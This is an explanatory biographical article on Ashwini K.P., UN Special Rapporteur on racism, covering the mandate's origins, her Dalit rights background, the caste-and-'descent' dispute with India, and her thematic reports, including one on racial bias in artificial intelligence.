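# Ashwini K.P.: from Dalit rights research to UN Special Rapporteur on racism

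## The office of UN Special Rapporteur on racism and its remit

Ashwini K.P. is an Indian political scientist and an activist for the rights of Dalits, the communities at the bottom of the caste order, formerly called "untouchable". Since 1 November 2022 she has been the United Nations Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism, a post that also covers racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance. She is the sixth person to hold the post.

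The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 member states in Geneva, appoints Special Rapporteurs, independent experts who each examine and report on one subject or country. The Council took over the system in 2006 from its predecessor, the Commission on Human Rights. The Commission's authority dated from 1967, when the UN's Economic and Social Council recognised that the Commission could study situations with "a consistent pattern of violations", according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Special Rapporteurs on Human Rights*. The Geneva International Centre for Justice (GICJ), an advocacy group, counts 56 mandates of this general kind in its briefing *HRC59*.

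The UN human rights office advertises vacant posts, and anyone may apply, according to the International Service for Human Rights in *How Special Procedures are nominated and appointed*. The office screens out applicants who do not meet the minimum requirements and publishes the remaining applications, and the Human Rights Council makes the appointment. Special rapporteurs are not UN staff and receive no financial compensation from the UN, though the human rights office gives them administrative and logistical support, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. They serve in a personal capacity, so Ashwini K.P. does not represent India. Their findings and recommendations do not bind any state.

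### The founding resolution

The Commission on Human Rights (1993) created the post in resolution 1993/20, which it adopted without a vote on 2 March 1993. It decided to appoint a special rapporteur on racism for three years and asked for annual reports. Some press reports date the post to 1994, probably because of a second resolution, 1994/64, in which the Commission asked the rapporteur to examine discrimination against "Blacks, Arabs and Muslims", xenophobia, "negrophobia" and anti-Semitism.

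Schäfer (2001), in *The United Nations' Struggle against Racism and Racial Discrimination*, traced the decision through the UN's meeting records and attributed it to both alarm and diplomacy. The alarm came from the Sub-Commission, a body under the Commission, where members had been discussing attacks on migrants and refugees in Western Europe and the rise of nationalism and anti-Semitism further east. In 1992 the UN Secretary-General reported to them a resurgence of racism "more particularly in Europe, the United States and Australia". Apartheid in South Africa, until then the main focus of the UN's work on racism, was ending.

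Pakistan and Turkey tabled the draft. Schäfer cites a report in *The Times* that Turkey resented the scrutiny of its treatment of Kurds and wanted more publicity for the treatment of Turkish workers in Germany. The first draft said racism was appearing in North America and Europe, but after negotiation the Commission settled for "particularly in developed countries". Schäfer gives one account in which Western states dropped their opposition in return for a Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, a post the Commission created the same year. The office therefore began with a focus on rich countries and their migrants, rather than on the caste discrimination that Ashwini K.P. worked on in India.

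### The terms of reference

Fifteen years later, the Human Rights Council set the terms that still govern the office in its *Mandate of the Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination* (2008), better known as resolution 7/34. The Council adopted it without a vote on 28 March 2008. African states were the main sponsors.

The Special Rapporteur's central task is to gather and exchange information "with all relevant sources", investigate alleged violations, and make concrete recommendations for action at national, regional and international level. The phrase "all relevant sources" allows the Rapporteur to take evidence from a village organisation as well as from a ministry.

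The Council listed fifteen issues for the holder to examine. The first is racism against Arabs, Africans, Asians, people of African or Asian descent, indigenous peoples, minorities, migrants, refugees, asylum-seekers and the other victims covered by the Durban Declaration. A separate item covers anti-Semitism, "Christianophobia" and Islamophobia. Many of the others concern what states do or fail to do, including institutional racism, laws that glorify historic injustices, racial profiling in the name of counter-terrorism, and impunity for racist acts. The Council also listed hate speech and the growth of political parties with xenophobic platforms. The items on remedies cover human rights education, respect for cultural diversity, good practice, and whether governments' measures for victims work.

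The resolution does not mention caste or Dalits, and it uses the word "descent" only in the phrases about African and Asian descent. A rapporteur who wants to work on caste has to do so under the resolution's other terms. They can do so because the Council put "inter alia" before its list, which leaves the list open, and included minorities and the victims recognised at Durban.

The same resolution also sets more general duties. The rapporteur is to maintain a dialogue with governments, give technical help to states that ask for it, coordinate with other UN bodies, and bring a gender perspective into all this work, including by reporting on women and racism. She is also "to play a role of advocacy", so campaigning is part of the job, although the Council holds her to the code of conduct that covers all its experts.

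### "Descent", the Durban Declaration and the convention's committee

Resolution 7/34 does not define racism, so the UN relies on the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination, a 1965 treaty that the Council reaffirmed in the resolution's opening lines. Under Article 1 of the convention, treating people differently, shutting them out, restricting them or favouring others over them counts as racial discrimination if it is "based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin" and if its aim or result is to deny or weaken their equal enjoyment of human rights in public life. This definition covers unequal effects even without proof of intent. Because it lists descent separately from race and colour, a person can suffer racial discrimination in the legal sense at the hands of someone of the same race.

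Maurice Glélé-Ahanhanzo of Benin, who held the office for the rest of the 1990s, reached a similar conclusion. As Schäfer recounts, he told the General Assembly in his 1994 report that the convention's definition covers hostility within a single race or between ethnic groups. He was not writing specifically about caste, and the Indian government and UN bodies have long disagreed about whether "descent" includes it.

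The office also relies on the Durban Declaration, which states adopted, with a programme of action, at the UN's world conference against racism in Durban, South Africa, in 2001. The declaration is a political commitment, not a treaty. The Human Rights Council (2023) has called it a milestone because it addressed the historical roots of present-day racism and because states acknowledged in it that slavery and the slave trade were, and should always have been, crimes against humanity. The declaration repeats the convention's grounds, including descent. In resolution 7/34, the Council told the Special Rapporteur to follow up on the declaration's implementation.

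The convention has its own monitoring body, the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination. States that have joined the convention elect the Committee's 18 experts, who review the reports those states must file on how they apply the treaty. The Committee supervises only these states, whereas the Special Rapporteur, a single person who answers to the Council, may take up the conduct of any state.

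Schäfer left open whether a second mechanism was necessary. The Commission had created the post without consulting the committee, and he quotes the scholar Michael Banton, who thought that the need for the post "was not evident" because no one had proposed to confine it to states outside the committee's reach. By July 2000, 156 states had joined the convention, so even then the post reached few additional states. The better argument for the office is its subject matter and speed. The convention's definition only partly covers xenophobic party platforms and hatred of religious communities. A Special Rapporteur can also write to a government at once, while the committee was waiting for many overdue state reports when Schäfer wrote. In resolution 7/34, the Council asked the holder to consult the treaty bodies and avoid "unnecessary duplication".

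### Communications, country visits and reports

A communication is a letter from the Special Rapporteur about an alleged violation, usually to a government. It starts with a complaint, which may come from a victim or an organisation. According to guidance for complainants from CGLJ, a legal organisation, the sender has to identify the alleged victim and perpetrator, state the date and place, describe what happened in detail, and give their own name, which the UN keeps confidential. The Special Rapporteur then raises the allegation with the state, using an urgent appeal if the case is time-sensitive. According to GICJ's *The 53rd Session of the Human Rights Council*, the aim is to get the national authorities to investigate. The Special Rapporteur has no power beyond this. In resolution 7/34 the Council "requests" governments to reply promptly and supply the information, but it sets no penalty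 for failing to reply. A communication records an allegation that the Special Rapporteur thought serious enough to raise, not a finding that it is true, and should be read with the government's reply, if there is one.

The Special Rapporteur can visit a country only with its government's consent. The Council only urges governments to "seriously consider responding promptly and favourably" to requests for visits. If invited, the Special Rapporteur carries out an official fact-finding mission and then submits a public report with recommendations. Because visits depend on consent, a list of them is a poor guide to where racism is worst, or even to where the Special Rapporteur most wanted to go.

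The Special Rapporteur has the most freedom in the two annual reports, one to the Council in Geneva and one to the General Assembly in New York. Most are thematic, examining a single problem across many countries. According to the Promise Institute's *Former UN Special Rapporteur on Racism*, a page about Ashwini K.P.'s predecessor E. Tendayi Achiume, the expert prepares by looking into conditions in different countries, consulting governments, specialists and non-governmental organisations, reading existing studies, and working out how human rights standards apply. Achiume's subjects ranged from reparations for slavery to citizenship law and digital technologies.

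The expert presents the report in person, and states respond in what the UN calls an interactive dialogue. Speaking times are short. For the dialogue with Ashwini K.P. on 2 July 2026, the Human Rights Council's programme entry, *Item 9* (2026), allotted each speaker a minute and a half. The rapporteur does not choose the subject of every report. The same entry lists her thematic report, a report on a country visit, and one on the glorification of Nazism that the General Assembly had requested in its own resolution.

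### Renewing the mandate and replacing the holder

The office exists for three years at a time. Since 2008 the Council has extended it in resolutions 16/33 (2011), 25/32 (2014), 34/35 (2017), 43/36 (2020) and 52/36 (2023), each time without a vote and on the terms of resolution 7/34. Most of these resolutions are short and formulaic. In the 2020 resolution, the Council also asked the holder to advise states on eliminating racism as they pursue the UN's development goals for 2030, and in the preamble it named descent among the grounds on which there should be no distinction between people.

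The Human Rights Council most recently renewed the mandate in resolution 61/35 on 31 March 2026, the last day of its spring session. UN Web TV's listing for the *55th Meeting* (2026) shows that Kenya submitted the draft for the African states. The UN was short of cash, and the Council cut some other experts, including the Special Rapporteurs on torture and on housing, to one General Assembly report every two years. The racism mandate still requires yearly reports to both the Council and the General Assembly, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixty-First Regular Session after Adopting 38 Resolutions* (2026).

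A separate rule governs her time in office, since these decisions were not votes of confidence in the person holding the post. The Human Rights Council's president set out the rule in *Terms of office of special procedure mandate-holders* on 18 June 2008. Nobody may hold one such position for more than six years, which for thematic posts means two three-year terms. Before the second term begins, the president gives the Council any information about "persistent non-compliance" with the code of conduct. If there is none, the Council extends the term.

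Ashwini K.P. started work as UN Special Rapporteur on racism on 1 November 2022, according to one of her reports. Her first three-year term ended in autumn 2025. The Council's programme still listed her as Special Rapporteur in July 2026, so she is now in her second term. She will reach the six-year limit at the end of October 2028. The mandate, as renewed in 2026, runs some months beyond that, so a successor should take it over.

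These texts establish what a holder may and must do, but they are a poor guide to how any one holder will use the office. In 1994, for example, the Commission expressly added discrimination against Muslims to Glélé-Ahanhanzo's brief, but he proposed leaving the subject to the Special Rapporteur on religious intolerance. He also understood his mandate as chiefly concerning developed countries, but later visited Brazil, Colombia and Kuwait.

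## Education, research and activism in India, and the 2022 appointment

Ashwini K.P. was 36 when the Human Rights Council appointed her. Most information about her earlier life comes from interviews she gave around that time and from short biographies that probably draw on her own CV. A few organisations that worked with her can confirm particular episodes.

### Upbringing and education

Ashwini K.P. comes from Kolar district in the southern Indian state of Karnataka, according to *‘Will focus on intersectionality and gender’, says Ashwini K.P*, an interview with her in the Indian legal news site The Leaflet. Her Ambedkarite family followed the anti-caste thought of B.R. Ambedkar, the Dalit jurist who led the drafting of India's constitution. Her parents introduced her to Dalit and other progressive movements at a young age. She credits them with her readiness to name her caste in public,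 which she calls a privilege that many Dalits do not have.

Ashwini's father was a senior government official. Torres's *Indian from marginalized Dalit community named UN envoy against racism* attributes the family's rise to reservations, the quotas in public jobs and universities for Dalits and other disadvantaged groups. Ashwini said in that interview that her classmates, and later her fellow lecturers, discussed whether people who got in under the quotas deserved their places. In other interviews, she said she had met hostility and lost opportunities because she spoke openly about caste. She named no institution or incident, so her own account is the only evidence for these experiences.

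Ashwini earned her first degree at Mount Carmel College and a master's in political science at St. Joseph's College, both in Bengaluru. She then earned an MPhil, a research degree below the doctorate, and a PhD in South Asian studies at Jawaharlal Nehru University (JNU) in New Delhi.

Her doctoral thesis is the closest link between her studies and her present post. In The News Minute's *Dalit woman appointed UN Special Rapporteur says caste a global phenomenon*, she gave its title as *International dimension of Dalit human rights: A case study of India and Nepal*. It compares the legal position and rights of Dalits in the two countries, with particular attention to the UN's human rights mechanisms. For her research, she talked to senior Dalit activists and academics in India and abroad, many of whom had worked with UN bodies. She said their experience taught her how caste and race are similar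 and where the comparison becomes complicated.

She did not describe the thesis's conclusions in either of these interviews. The International Dalit Solidarity Network (IDSN), which campaigns against caste discrimination, credits her with "several publications" on discrimination but names none. It is therefore hard to judge her scholarship from the material around her appointment.

### Activism, teaching and work for Amnesty

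At JNU she joined the United Dalit Students' Forum, a social and cultural group that dates from 1991. Project Mukti's *Community Shout Out* (2022) also names her as a founder member of a second group, the Birsa Ambedkar Phule Students Association, which started at the university in 2014. Its name joins an Adivasi leader to two anti-caste thinkers. (Adivasis are India's indigenous communities.)

In the same year she went to Geneva with an IDSN delegation and took part in an event on caste-based violence against women, held alongside the Human Rights Council's June session. According to IDSN, the trip made her interested in working with UN mechanisms. The Leaflet described her as part of "the UN delegation that represented Indian Dalits", which makes the visit sound more official than it was, since IDSN is a campaigning network and she attended a side event. The trip is one of the better documented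 episodes of her early career because IDSN organised the delegation and published a photograph of her there.

According to Project Mukti, Ashwini took part in Dalit History Month, an annual effort by Dalits to research and publish their own history. During the 2015 events she called the making of India's constitution a milestone because, she said, no earlier legal document had made caste discrimination and untouchability crimes. In 2019 she was a lead researcher and writer for the project. She still admired the constitution in 2022, when she told The Leaflet that India had good laws and policies for Dalits and Adivasis but carried them out poorly. She blamed apathy in the police and other enforcement agencies, and the impunity of some communities.

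Her work extended beyond Dalit politics when she became a senior campaigner on business and human rights at Amnesty International India. She worked on the land rights of Adivasis in Chhattisgarh and Odisha, two mining states in central and eastern India. In her application to the UN, quoted in The Wire (2022), she described the people she had worked with as victims of illegal land acquisition. Deccan Herald (2022) adds that she studied how mining affected them. She told The News Minute that she recognised much of her own experience in the lives of Adivasi women, and that Dalits and Adivasis both suffer discrimination based on descent and occupation. Several biographies confirm that she held the job, but the account of what she learned from it is her own.

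Sources differ on Ashwini's teaching posts. She told The Leaflet that she had been an assistant professor at both Mount Carmel and St. Joseph's. IDSN lists her as guest faculty at Mount Carmel and a lecturer at St. Joseph's, while Deccan Herald calls her a professor at St. Joseph's. The Wire and Stanford APARC's *Global Perspective of Caste and Race Within UN Mechanisms* (2023) both give her rank at St. Joseph's as assistant professor, which is probably right. Her rank at Mount Carmel remains uncertain. She had left St. Joseph's by the time of the appointment, as The Wire acknowledged in a correction.

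She also co-founded Zariya: Women's Alliance for Dignity and Equality, a non-profit. It focuses on marginalised women and "knowledge creation", according to a UN event biography on the event-planning site Sched. She used the same phrase for Dalit History Month. The biographies include no founding date or particular project, so they are weak evidence of what Zariya has achieved.

### Her position on caste and race

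Ashwini K.P. argues that caste and race work in similar ways and that the UN should take caste as seriously as race, though she does not treat caste as a kind of race. In The News Minute she spoke of "the need to address caste with similar rigour like that of race", and promised to work for international recognition of caste as a form of discrimination. She also argued that caste is now a global problem because it affects people well beyond South Asia.

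Asked in the same interview how Ambedkar saw racism, she replied that he thought caste and racism were similar but considered caste worse because of untouchability. She was reporting his view, and her own request for similar rigour does not depend on it. A person can think that the UN has neglected caste without believing that Dalits suffer more than, say, Black Americans. Equal treatment is also the easier position for someone whose office has to serve the victims of both.

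She was more careful when interviewers asked what she would do about caste in the job. She told The Leaflet that her mandate was specifically about race and related intolerance, and that other UN bodies worked on discrimination by descent and occupation. She acknowledged to Torres "a lot of expectation that I should focus on caste", but pointed out that no UN convention mentions the word. Many Dalit activists and academics, she said, believed that an explicit mention would let the UN address caste directly "instead of beating around the bush".

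Ashwini told The Leaflet that she wanted to concentrate on gender and intersectionality, the idea that discrimination on several grounds at once differs from the separate forms added together. She told The News Minute that people had long discussed Dalit women's problems as matters of gender, with little or no attention to caste. She returned to intersectionality in a report to the UN Human Rights Council's *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance* (2025) debate. According to The Quint's *Dalit Scholar Is 1st Indian UN Special Rapporteur on Racism*, she also planned to work on Islamophobia, migrant workers in West Asia, and the use of social media to spread hatred of Dalit, African and Muslim women.

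### Does "descent" include caste?

How far Ashwini can press the case on caste depends partly on a legal argument that predates her career. The racial discrimination convention lists "descent" among its grounds but doesn't define it. In 1996 the treaty's monitoring committee told India that the word covers caste. In 2002 the committee gave all member states the same reading in its general recommendation 29, a published interpretation of the treaty, where it wrote that descent includes "forms of social stratification such as caste and analogous systems of inherited status".

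India has never accepted that "descent" in the convention covers caste. It set out its reasons in detail in the *Combined twentieth and twenty-first periodic reports submitted by India* (2023). Its main argument is historical. India itself proposed the word when states drafted the convention in 1965, because several of them found "national origin" ambiguous. By India's account, "descent" referred to a person's earlier nationality or the region their ancestors came from. No delegate connected the word with caste. Only Indian delegates mentioned caste, and they did so twice, to make sure the treaty would not forbid India's quotas.

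The government also notes that India's constitution, which is 15 years older than the convention, lists race, caste and descent as separate grounds in its article on public employment. It argues that Indians of different castes belong to the same race and ethnic stock.

The last point is the weakest, because the convention lists descent separately from race, so showing that caste is not race leaves the question open. The constitution is better evidence of what Indian officials meant by "descent" in 1965, but it cannot settle the meaning of a treaty among many states. The drafting history is India's best argument, but the usual rules of treaty interpretation put the ordinary meaning of the words and the purpose of the treaty first, and use drafting records mainly to confirm a reading or settle an ambiguity. People inherit caste, so it falls quite naturally under "descent". India's concern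 for its quotas also slightly weakens its case. If caste lay wholly outside the treaty, quotas for lower castes needed no protection from it, though a delegate might have wanted the assurance anyway. On balance, the committee has the better reading, but India's is not frivolous.

India and the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination have long repeated the same positions on caste. At India's review in 2007, its representative complained that the committee had raised caste only decades after it was established. In *Concluding observations of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination* (2007), the committee noted the objection and maintained its view. It also welcomed the Indian prime minister's statement, two months earlier, that the only parallel to untouchability was apartheid. The Indian government thus made the comparison with racism in a speech at home but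 rejected its legal consequences in Geneva.

India's next report was due in January 2010 and arrived thirteen years late, as a coalition of human rights groups pointed out in FIDH's *Alternative report to the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination* (2026). In its own report, the government supplied information about Scheduled Castes, the official category that largely corresponds to Dalits, but said it did so "out of courtesy" and had no obligation to.

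The review finally took place on 11 and 12 August 2026. The Indian delegation, led by Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, called general recommendation 29 unacceptable, according to UN Geneva's meeting summary, *Experts of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination Welcome its* (2026). It also said that questions about intersectionality, which Ashwini K.P. chose as a priority, were outside the committee's mandate. The committee's chair, Gün Kut, replied that India seemed to believe it did not need the committee's advice on caste, and asked it to reconsider. Another member said that India had failed to answer the committee's urgent letters properly because of its position on caste.

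The delegation nevertheless discussed caste at length. It reported about 55,000 recorded cases of atrocities against Scheduled Castes in 2024 and described India's reserved seats and jobs and its relief payments to victims. Mehta warned the committee not to take this discussion as acceptance of a wider mandate.

In its *Concluding observations on the combined twentieth and twenty-first periodic reports of India* (2026), published on 25 August, the committee also kept to its position, reaffirming in the same words as in 2007 that the convention fully covers caste. It listed reports of segregated neighbourhoods, killings of couples who married across caste lines, and the continued use of Dalits to clean sewers. It also noted that Dalits had registered only 18 complaints in 2024 under the law against untouchability, and warned that low numbers may reflect fear or distrust of the courts. The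 next day India's foreign ministry rejected "politically motivated highly malicious references" in the findings, as IANS's *'Politically motivated, highly malicious': India denounces UN racial discrimination committee remarks* (2026) reported. The ministry said it would answer the committee through the established procedure.

The dispute has no obvious resolution. The committee can interpret the treaty but cannot compel India to agree. Because India has not made the declaration that allows individual complaints, a Dalit who suffers discrimination cannot raise the question by bringing a case to the committee.

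Ashwini K.P.'s personal experience of caste was unusual for the post, but earlier rapporteurs had shared her view that the mandate covers caste. Doudou Diène, Githu Muigai and Mutuma Ruteere had all affirmed that it implicitly does, according to IDSN's *UN Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism*. When India told the Council in July 2020 that caste was not race and was an internal matter, E. Tendayi Achiume answered that caste came within her mandate if it involved any of the convention's grounds, including descent.

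### The selection in 2022

The post became vacant when Achiume resigned about a year before the end of her second term. She had taken office in November 2017, and ISHR's *Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism* (2019) gave October 2023 as the expected end of her tenure. GANHRI's *Call for applications for the Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism* (2022) attributes the vacancy to the holder's resignation, as do The Wire and The Quint, so Torres's statement that she had "completed her term" is wrong. The call set a deadline of 18 August 2022 and asked for "extensive and internationally recognized" experience in human rights.

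Candidates do not need a nomination from their government, according to GQUAL's *Special Procedures and Expert Mechanisms*, so an Indian critic of caste could apply without India's support. A Consultative Group of five ambassadors, one from each UN region, ranks the applicants, interviews about five of them, and sends three names to the Council's president. The president usually takes the group's first choice, according to ISHR, but may pick another to balance regions or sexes.

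The three candidates in 2022 were Ashwini K.P., Joshua Castellino, who is also from India, and Unity Dow of Botswana, a former judge and government minister. The Wire reported that the group had shortlisted Ashwini K.P. for her commitment to the subject and her practical work on it, above all in Asia. IDSN attributes the same reasons to the president, who may have repeated the group's wording. Neither account lists her research among the reasons. The accounts also don't give the group's ranking, so it is unclear whether she was its first choice or the president moved her up.

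In her application, Ashwini wrote of "belonging to a marginalised community myself" and presented her work on caste, her campaigning with Adivasis and her research as preparation for the post. According to The Quint, she saw the role as a chance to combine her academic and activist experience.

The president, Federico Villegas of Argentina, announced his proposal on 4 October. Three days later, he asked the Council to endorse his candidates for four vacant posts, and it did so without a vote, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 44th meeting* (2022). The record shows no objection from India, then a Council member, or from anyone else. That is slight evidence of support for Ashwini, since the members approved all four appointments together. The record does not name the candidates, but the Council announced her appointment on social media that day, and the Universal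 Rights Group's *Report on the 51st session of the Human Rights Council* lists the racism post as going to India.

The Quint dates the decision to 21 October, which must be a mistake because the session had closed two weeks earlier. The Wire and The Quint correctly give her term as three years. Deccan Herald gives six, which is the limit for two terms combined.

Many reports called her the first Asian in the post, and ISHR's list of earlier holders bears this out. All five came from Africa.

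| Holder | Country | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Maurice Glélé-Ahanhanzo | Benin | 1993–2002 |
| Doudou Diène | Senegal | 2002–2008 |
| Githu Muigai | Kenya | 2008–2011 |
| Mutuma Ruteere | Kenya | 2011–2017 |
| E. Tendayi Achiume | Zambia | 2017–2022 |
| Ashwini K.P. | India | since November 2022 |

ISHR says Glélé-Ahanhanzo served until July 2008, which must be wrong because it also says Diène started in August 2002. Regardless of this error, Ashwini K.P. is the first Asian, the first Indian and the first person from outside Africa to hold the office, and the second woman, after Achiume. Project Mukti also called her the first Dalit to become a UN Special Rapporteur on any subject, but a list of the holders of this one post is not enough to verify that claim.

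## Her thematic reports, including the one on artificial intelligence

By July 2026 Ashwini K.P. had presented six thematic reports on subjects she chose and had announced a seventh. She submits each with a companion report, which the General Assembly requests, on the glorification of Nazism. The table lists both kinds of report. Human Rights Council documents have numbers that begin with A/HRC, and the rest are General Assembly documents.

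| Presented | Body | Subject she chose | Document | Companion report on Nazism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Council | Her strategic vision and priorities | A/HRC/53/60 | A/HRC/53/62 |
| October 2023 | Assembly | Online racist hate speech | A/78/538 | A/78/302 |
| July 2024 | Council | Artificial intelligence | A/HRC/56/68 | Presented 8 July 2024 |
| Late 2024 | Assembly | Special measures, such as quotas | A/79/316 | A/79/195 |
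| July 2025 | Council | Intersectionality | A/HRC/59/62 | A/HRC/59/63 |
| Late 2025 (announced) | Assembly | Conflict and racial discrimination | – | Announced |
| July 2026 | Council | Racism in sport | A/HRC/62/55 | A/HRC/62/56 |

### The priorities of 2023

Ashwini K.P. presented her inaugural report on 10 July 2023. She told the Council that there had been "a groundswell of commitment" to fighting racism, but that it had yet to improve enough lives (UN Geneva, 2023). GICJ reports that she took the Durban Declaration as her guide and promised to include historical analysis in all her work. She named several groups who still suffer from the effects of colonialism and slavery, including people who face discrimination based on descent, such as caste. Her programme therefore included caste from the start, though grouping it with the effects of colonialism is awkward because caste is much older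 than European rule in India.

Her two announced priorities were intersectionality and the link between digital technology and racism, beginning with hate speech online. Three of her next six subjects came directly from this plan, namely hate speech, artificial intelligence and intersectionality. The other three were special measures, conflict and sport. She has not devoted a report to Islamophobia or to migrant workers in West Asia, both of which she had mentioned in interviews in 2022, but she discusses them in other reports.

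Governments mostly welcomed the plan. Some delegates asked how states could curb online hatred without harming free expression, and UN Women, the UN's agency for women's rights, urged her to look at artificial intelligence. Pakistan, speaking for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of mainly Muslim states, made the sharpest criticism. It called the burning of the Quran a contemporary form of racism and accused the UN's human rights bodies of staying silent about it.

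A month later she blamed a lack of political will for how little had come of the Durban Declaration, especially in states with a history of colonialism and slavery, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Group of Independent Eminent Experts* (2024). She also pointed to missing data and poorly funded UN bodies.

### How she makes the reports

Ashwini starts each of her main reports with a public call for evidence and combines the submissions with academic studies, journalism and the findings of other UN bodies. Human rights clinics at the law schools of Harvard and Stanford helped with the research on artificial intelligence.

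The people who answer her calls for submissions are those with a concern and the time to write, so they are not a representative sample. If similar accounts arrive from many countries, they are good evidence that a pattern exists, and she can then argue about what the law requires. She cannot tell from them how common the problem is, or separate the effect of race from that of poverty or place. In her report on artificial intelligence, for example, she cites a group of Brazilian experts who found that 90 per cent of people arrested in Brazilian cities after a facial recognition match were of African descent. She does not give their share of all arrests in those cities, so readers cannot tell from the figure how much the software added to existing police bias.

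### Online hate speech and artificial intelligence

In her first thematic report to the General Assembly, Ashwini K.P. called online racist hate speech "a global phenomenon". She had planned to examine how it affects people who face several kinds of discrimination, and how it relates to hate crime offline. The report also covers the use of artificial intelligence to moderate social media.

She devoted a whole report to artificial intelligence, which the UN Human Rights Council published on 3 June 2024. In it she disputes the belief that technology is neutral. Training data can leave a group out or carry past prejudice forward. For example, police records show more crime where police have patrolled most, so predictive software sends officers back there, and the new arrests feed the next prediction. Design choices can discriminate even when the data are representative, as when a lender's software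 uses credit scores to measure risk. Governments may also deliberately use a tool to target an ethnic group. Victims struggle to prove discrimination in court because nobody may be able to trace how a system reached its decision. Her examples come from policing and security, health care and education, and some fit the argument only loosely. For instance, she cites an algorithm in the United Kingdom that lowered the predicted exam grades of 40 per cent of students in 2020, many of them at schools in poorer areas, but she gives no breakdown by race.

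Ashwini K.P. asked states to require, by law, checks for racial bias before anyone deploys an AI system, to consider banning systems with unacceptable risks, and to provide appeals with human review. She asked companies to consult affected groups, disclose how automated decisions work and keep monitoring their products. She welcomed the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act but objected to its exceptions for policing and migration. In its foreign ministry's *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism* (2024), Australia said it was "deeply concerned" by her findings. Most of her cases involve older systems for prediction and recognition, so her account of the mechanisms has aged better than the cases. Her Council reports of 2025 and 2026 were on other subjects, but Riznic (2026) recounts in *Confronting Structural Racism Beyond Legal Commitments*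 that regional groups of states raised algorithmic bias themselves in the July 2026 debate.

### Intersectionality from a racial justice perspective

Her subject at the General Assembly in 2024 was special measures, which are policies such as quotas that help a disadvantaged group reach equality. She supports them in education, employment and politics. They can still miss the people who need them most. For example, a group's poor women gain nothing if its reserved places all go to its men or its richer families. She took up this kind of problem in the report on intersectionality that the UN Human Rights Council published on 29 May 2025.

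The idea of intersectionality comes from Black feminists in the United States. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw named it in 1989, in a discussion of court cases that Black women had lost. Suppose a firm hires white women and Black men but no Black women. It can answer a claim of sex discrimination by pointing to the white women, and a claim of race discrimination by pointing to the Black men. A court that considers only one ground at a time will miss the exclusion of Black women. Ashwini K.P. uses the definition given by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, under which grounds of discrimination intersect when they interact "to produce distinct, unique and compounding experiences".

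She then extends the idea to caste. She argues that Dalit writers such as Baby Kamble, Urmila Pawar and Shailaja Paik have shown what feminists miss when they ignore caste, and that Dalit women remain marginal even in feminist circles. She discusses caste throughout this report, though she did not mention it in the one on artificial intelligence. She wants governments to collect data on caste and to give "caste-oppressed communities" a say in policy. She also lists caste oppression beside colonialism, enslavement and apartheid when writing about crimes against humanity. States agreed at Durban that slavery is a crime against humanity, but she cites no such agreement on caste and makes no separate legal case for it.

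Her main legal argument is that the general ban on discrimination already covers combinations of grounds. Several UN treaty committees have taken this view, including the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, which referred to intersectionality in a 2009 general recommendation. That is a fair answer to India's objection at its 2026 review that the subject lay outside the committee's mandate.

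She acknowledges that states wrote separate treaties for separate groups and that UN bodies apply the idea unevenly, sometimes doing little more than naming it. The European Court of Human Rights has reportedly never recognised it explicitly in a judgment. Nobody who answered her call described a case in which victims had effective access to a remedy for this kind of discrimination.

Drafting a law is also hard because no legislature can list every combination of identities. She quotes the scholar Ben Smith, who would have courts examine "underlying structures of inequality" instead of creating ever more categories. Legislatures would then not need a complete list, but judges would have wide discretion, and employers would find it harder to know in advance what the law forbids.

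The examples range from Black children in Brazilian schools to women on death row in the United States. One of the most convincing is *kafala*, the system in several Middle Eastern countries that ties a migrant's right to stay to one employer. Women who do domestic work live in the employer's home, where labour regulations do not apply. Their immigration status, sex and workplace each add to the danger they face.

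The statistics are less persuasive. She cites an Indian government survey from 2015–16 in which 70.4 per cent of Dalit women reported difficulty in getting health care, but she gives no figure for other women, so the reader cannot tell how much caste contributes. She reports that Roma women in Europe live on average 11 years less than other women, and attributes this to ethnicity and gender combined. Showing that gender plays a part would require a comparison with the gap among men, and the one male figure she gives, 13.4 years in Czechia, is also very large. The figures for Dalit and Roma women are evidence of serious deprivation, but neither isolates the interaction that the report is about.

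She therefore makes better data one of her main requests. Several European countries record people's national origin but not their race, so the figures may not distinguish a Black citizen whose grandparents were born in the country from other citizens. She asks states to collect data by race, ethnicity and caste, with people's consent and in categories they choose themselves. She also asks states to prohibit intersectional discrimination explicitly and to design quotas with the most excluded members of a group in mind. Finally, she calls for reparatory justice, meaning redress for historical wrongs and the inequalities they left behind, above all from the states that gained most from colonialism and slavery.

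When she presented the report on 3 July 2025, she called herself "a woman shaped by intersecting social realities" (*Statement by Ms. Ashwini K.P*, 2025). Jamaica, for the Caribbean states, backed her on reparations, according to GICJ. Pakistan again wanted more on Islamophobia. Sweden, for the Nordic and Baltic countries, accepted that discrimination has more than one axis but said states should apply the idea in a way that protects individual rights, equal treatment under the law and freedom of expression. It did not name any passage that failed this test. The concern is still reasonable, because the report recommends measures for groups, and a quota that helps one applicant can deny another a place.

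### Racism in sport

Her 2026 report was on sport, which the UN's work on racism had already covered. An earlier Special Rapporteur had reported on it to the General Assembly in 2014, as the Human Rights Council recalled in a draft resolution. In October 2025 the Council adopted another resolution, *A world of sports free from racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia* (2025), without a vote. It asked the High Commissioner for a progress report but did not ask Ashwini K.P. for anything, so the subject was her choice. It was a convenient one, because the Council was already interested and the men's football World Cup was due in the summer of 2026.

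The Advocates for Human Rights' *Call for input* (2026) listed her call for evidence on 11 March, with a deadline of 10 April 2026, which gave contributors about a month. The Swiss organisation humanrights.ch based its submission on documented cases, a petition by people affected and a report by campaigners to the UN committee on racial discrimination, according to its *Input for report on racism and sports* (2026). Such submissions can reveal incidents that a federation would rather not discuss. But advocates write them, and she had less than three months between the deadline and her presentation to check them.

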